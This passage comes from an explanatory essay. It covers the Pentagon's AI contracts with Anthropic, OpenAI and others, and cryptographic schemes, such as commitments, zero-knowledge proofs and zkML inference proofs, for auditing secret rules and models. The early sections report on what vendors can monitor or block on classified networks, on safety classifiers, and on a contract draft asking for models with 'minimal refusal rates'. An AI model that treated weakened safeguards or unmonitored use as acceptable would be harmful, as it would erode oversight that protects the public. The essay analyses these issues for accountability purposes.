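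OpenAI could terminate the contract if it discovered a breach, but only after the search had happened. Tillipman notes that contract disputes can take months or years, and that the usual remedy under standard federal contracts is money. Termination may not work in practice either. She cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling such systems without the government's approval.

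### What a company can see on a classified network

The lawsuits showed that Anthropic knew little about how the military used its model. Once Anthropic supplies Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The national security version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce through technology. In March, thezvi had reported that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Lin's account is more reliable because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not dispute.

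A company in this position mostly has to learn of a violation from someone else. Asking questions can also hurt the company. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software contractor about Claude's use in an operation, apparently the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited this as one reason for the designation, although Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Anthropic denies that the executive raised concerns. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he did not know.

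OpenAI may be able to see more. It says that it runs its own safety software in the cloud, including classifiers that flag or block prohibited requests, and that engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. If these safeguards work as described, they could stop a forbidden search before it happens, which no lawsuit could do. But a classifier would need to detect that a list of device numbers belonged to Americans, and the public does not know whether OpenAI's staff can read the flagged prompts.

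It is also unclear what happens if the software blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the block removed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that the quality of the models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

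### The documents The Intercept obtained

In September 2026 The Intercept published the most detailed account so far of the contracts. It had sued under FOIA, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the pages cover the July 2025 agreements and their later amendments.

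The contracts describe a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and the Pentagon could brief them on military missions and threats. The companies would also forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses the dangers of its own product.

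OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, is the only one in the release that covers classified networks. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight", which might have explained what OpenAI can see and what it can do about a violation. The xAI and Google papers contain no such section, but that may mean little because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

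A version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, caused the most argument. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day.

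OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it when the company objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard this. Days afterwards, the lawyer said it was not final. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date.

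The denials are consistent with each other and may well be true, since government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. Even so, the document at least indicates what the Pentagon wanted. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all of the section's text, so readers cannot check whether it still contains the phrase.

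The phrase also has more than one plausible meaning. Khlaaf thinks it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. But a customer can want fewer refusals for innocent reasons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The released text does not specify which requests the military's model should stop refusing.

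### Who should decide

The government's central argument rests on democracy, since voters elect the president and Congress but not Amodei or Altman. Todd Blanche, then the acting Attorney General, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, warns that the military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Officials told Axios that arguing with Anthropic over individual cases would be unworkable. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, is also uneasy that private companies are setting limits on warfare that states have a duty to set.

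This argument is persuasive about particular missions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. No commander should have to do that in the middle of an attack. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

This argument is less persuasive about general rules, such as whether the military may use AI to search bulk data on Americans. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy by memo, and voters cannot judge how officials apply it if the legal interpretations and most of the contract are secret. Relying on existing law doesn't mean elected lawmakers decided the question either, if Congress never considered what AI can do with a purchased database.

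OpenAI's clauses also give the company little control. Tillipman observes that Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets. A contract does little to restrain a party that interprets it and carries it out in secret, unless the supplier's own software can block a request.

### Putting the limits in statute

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. A statute would apply to every supplier, including one willing to accept any terms, and the Pentagon could not negotiate it away.

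The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would address part of the weapons issue by setting testing rules and requiring human judgment in planning attacks. But if lawmakers keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, Pentagon lawyers will continue to decide what it requires.

An earlier bill would have addressed the Tulsa search more directly. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying location records and certain other personal data from brokers. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. The ban would have made the purchase itself unlawful, whichever company's model the analyst planned to use.

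## A cryptographic proposal for checking secret rules

Even if Congress banned the purchase of location data, outsiders would need a way to check whether the military had obeyed. When the rule is secret, they usually have to take the agency's word for it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a record-keeping system that would let an agency prove to anyone that its secret records complied with a secret rule, without revealing either. The system combines two existing cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

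### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets an official prove later that she has not changed a secret document. She feeds the document and a long random number into a public formula, which produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the document from the string, and she cannot find a different document that produces the same string, so she cannot later swap one rule for another. To open the commitment, she releases the document and the random number, and anyone can rerun the formula and check that the result matches the published string.

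The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an enemy could discover a government's sealed limit on civilian deaths by feeding "5", "10" and "20" into the formula and seeing which result matched.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover might claim to have colored a map in three colors so that no two neighboring countries match, but not want to reveal the coloring. She swaps the colors at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and seals each country's color in its own envelope. A skeptic picks any border and opens the envelopes for the countries on either side. If the colors match, the claim is false. If they differ, the prover swaps the colors again, seals new envelopes and lets the skeptic choose another border.

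If the map has 100 borders and the coloring is faulty, the skeptic has at least a 1 percent chance of finding a bad border in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, a cheating prover would escape detection at most about once in 23,000 attempts. An honest prover reveals nothing, because the skeptic sees only two different colors chosen at random each round.

Mathematicians have shown how to turn almost any check that a computer can run on a secret document into a coloring problem of this kind. Newer methods are much faster and don't require the agency and the checker to exchange messages, so the agency can publish one short proof that anyone can check.

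### From a sealed rule to a proof

Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, apply these tools to decisions that governments and companies make by computer. An agency would go through four steps:

1. It commits to its rule and publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as the Federal Register.
2. For each decision, it commits to the inputs and to the outcome.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed outcome.
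4. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and check that the contents match.

Suppose a secret rule lets an analyst search for an American's messages only if a lawyer approved the search in the previous seven days. The inputs are the name, the approval, and the dates of the approval and the search, and the outcome is "allowed". The agency proves that it knows a rule *f*, inputs *x* and an outcome *z* that match the three published commitments, and that *f*(*x*) = *z*. Outsiders see only the commitments and the proof, so they cannot tell what the time limit is, or even that the rule concerns approvals.

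They can tell that the agency applied the same rule to every search that cites the same commitment. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a general version, in which one commitment supports proofs of many later statements. If the agency changes its rule, it has to publish a new commitment, so the public learns when the rule changes. That would help with promises like the Biden administration's promise to follow a secret limit on which businesses it would compel to assist with Section 702 surveillance.

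Dated commitments also make it hard to change the record later. If OLC had published a commitment to its written advice on the boat strikes before the first attack, it could later prove what that advice was. Goldwasser and Park's scheme prevents backdating by storing the commitments on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant can secretly alter. In one variant, an agency would have to pay a fee for violating a rule, but the record of the violation would stay secret.

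An agency might still refuse to open a commitment, or say it had lost the random number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing contents. American judges can respond similarly when a litigant deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Such protocols are easy to get wrong. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) reports that in one of Kroll's designs, anyone subject to a decision could falsely accuse the authority of misconduct. A judge could not then rely on true complaints, because false ones could also be convincing. In his early analysis, Kroll had considered only how to catch a dishonest authority.

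### A prototype for sealed court orders

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) built and timed a prototype for ordinary criminal investigations. American investigators use court orders to get customers' data from companies such as Google. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects do not find out, and forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed a public cover sheet for each order. The researchers wanted to give the public stronger assurance than the cover sheets would, while revealing less.

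The design uses a public ledger that participants can add entries to but nobody can delete entries from. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. When investigators take the order to a company, they post a commitment to their request and a proof that the request matches the judge's order. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that it stayed within the order. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the original commitment.

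This would make orders harder to forge. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under the design, each forged order would have needed a matching commitment from a judge on the ledger.

The ledger could tip off a suspect, for example if a judge in a district with few orders suddenly posted one. To prevent this, judges could post anonymously as members of a larger group of courts. Investigators could also prove that their request matched one of up to 1,000 orders without identifying which. Because the ledger is permanent, an enemy could copy it and wait for computers powerful enough to uncover what it hides. For the most sensitive uses, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that reveal nothing, however powerful the computer.

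The system needed only modest computing resources, even on 2018 hardware. On a machine with 16 processor cores, creating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took between a few milliseconds and about a third of a second. Each proof was only 287 bytes long, about the length of two or three sentences. The system also needs a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later create convincing proofs of false statements. The researchers would have several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, do the setup jointly, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest.

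Courts could also publish national totals without any judge disclosing her own figures. Each judge splits her number into 12 shares that look random and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts, which calculate the total together. With simulated data from 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. More complicated counts, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes.

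The prototype proved a fairly simple fact, that two sealed texts were identical. For instance, it could show that the email address in a request was the one the judge had approved. The rule was public and only the records were secret. The timings are therefore good evidence that checking sealed records is practical, but weaker evidence that the method would be practical for a long, complicated sealed rule.

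Frankle and colleagues suggest extending the system to the surveillance court, which has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. One safeguard would work less well there, because much foreign intelligence never reaches a trial. If investigators and a company agreed to keep a search off the ledger, the researchers would rely on a trial judge to ask for the missing entries when prosecutors used the data.

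### An example with 1,000 searches

Suppose an agency logs 1,000 searches and five of them lack the required approval. An inspector checks 50 at random. She misses all five only if they are among the 950 she did not pick. The probability of that is:

(950 × 949 × 948 × 947 × 946) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.77

She therefore has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one. To raise it to 95 percent, she would have to check about 450 searches.

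A proof can cover the whole log. If five of 1,000 searches lacked approval, the agency could not produce a valid proof that all 1,000 had it. It could publish nothing, or a proof covering only the other 995, but either would expose the gap.

Suppose analysts ran another 200 searches with a tool that kept no logs, much as FBI staff did with their search filter. The inspector's sample cannot include these searches, and the agency can leave them out of its proof. The two methods differ in which other problems they catch.

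| Problem | Inspector checks 50 logged searches | Agency proves compliance for the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Five logged searches lack approval | 23 percent chance of finding one | No valid proof is possible |
| A lawyer approves searches without reading the requests | She may notice if she questions the lawyer | The proof is still valid |
| An analyst invents a reason for a search | She may notice if it is in her sample | The proof is still valid |
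| Analysts search outside the log | She finds nothing | The proof is still valid |

An agency that published proofs would therefore still need inspectors. They could spend less time looking for missing forms and more time checking whether the information on the forms was true. They could also compare the number of logged searches with a separate count from the database.

Encryption could prevent some unlogged searches. Frankle and colleagues describe an earlier design by Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh that gives investigators access to data only when they have legal authorization. But engineers would have to encrypt every copy of the data, including any that analysts had exported to another program.

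### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the agency applied its rule correctly to the inputs it sealed. The result can still be wrong if an informant lied or a clerk mistyped a phone number.

A proof also doesn't show that the rule is lawful. Kroll and colleagues warn that checking software against its specification doesn't establish whether the specification is lawful or good policy. The NSA's alert list could have passed such a check if the agency had written its own reading of "archived data" into the sealed rule. An agency could even seal a rule that allows every search and publish valid proofs of compliance for years.

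An agency can partly address this by also proving facts about the secret rule itself, such as that a watch-list rule never considers religion or would give the same result if the person's sex were different. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. A rule that ignores religion can still single out Muslims if it relies on travel history or neighborhood.

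Vague legal standards are an even harder problem. No formula can compute proportionality, for example. An army could prove that an officer signed an assessment, or that the estimated number of deaths was below 20, but neither would prove that the attack was proportionate. Because a number is easier to prove than a judgment, the scheme might even encourage governments to replace one with the other, as Israeli officers reportedly did without any cryptography.

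*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) argues that the procedures for bulk surveillance should be public law, which citizens can read and challenge, and that cryptography should protect only the details of particular investigations. This is close to Manes's view, and it is the better use of the technology. If the rule is public and the records are secret, citizens can use a proof to check that the agency followed a rule they can judge. If the rule is secret too, they learn only that the agency was consistent, and they still depend on a court or committee to read the rule and object to it.

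### Proving what an AI model did

With AI, the decision rule may be a model with billions of numerical settings, known as weights. An agency could commit to the weights and then prove that this exact model produced a given output from a given input. This would help with updates to weapons software. If the Pentagon's reviewers kept a commitment to the version they tested, the department could prove after an attack that the drone had used that version, as long as the drone had recorded its inputs.

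Many AI models also make random choices, so an official could run one repeatedly until it gave the answer she wanted. Kroll and colleagues propose deriving all the random choices from a single starting number that the agency does not control. Anyone with access to the records could then repeat the run and get the same result.

Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) still needed almost nine minutes on ordinary processors to prove a calculation of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) by GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Graphics processors and newer methods are much faster. *Sable* (November 2026) covers a model with 32 billion weights. Other papers prove parts of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training more generally.

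| Work | What it proves | Model size | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | A model's output | About 0.8 billion weights | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| *Sable* | A model's output | 32 billion | Roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| *VeriLoRA* | Fine-tuning calculations | 13 billion | 249 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Training calculations | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights |

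*Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, an earlier system, though part of the gain comes from better hardware. It is not yet zero-knowledge, so it would not suit a classified model. However, the paper reports that a rival system, FlashProve, is zero-knowledge, handles a much larger model and needs about as much computation for each weight the model actually uses.

At Sable's speed, cost may no longer be the main obstacle. Goitein estimates that the government collects close to a billion internet transactions a year under Section 702. If a model with 32 billion weights read 1,000 tokens of each, proving all of its work would occupy roughly 500 to 800 graphics processors for a year, which a large intelligence agency could afford.

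Faster methods give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's entire calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a small sample of it for checking. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the output of a model with 7 billion weights. But the sample exposes some of the model's weights and internal values, which an agency might consider classified. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the proofs small by dividing a model into parts and proving each separately. Each of its proofs is under 4 kilobytes, whereas an older tool's grew to more than 14 megabytes before the computer ran out of memory.

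Auditors can also use these tools to check a model they are not allowed to see. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) draws on cryptographic commitments, which let the owner reveal one value, prove it is correct, and keep the rest secret. An auditor might confirm that a confidential model passed a particular test and that the agency uses the same model in practice, but she would still need to know whether the test resembled real conditions. A proof that a targeting program gave a man a score of 83 also does not show that he is a militant.

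In August 2018 MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a trial version of their court-order prototype, AUDIT, with federal judges. It is unclear whether any court, army or intelligence agency has since used such a scheme.
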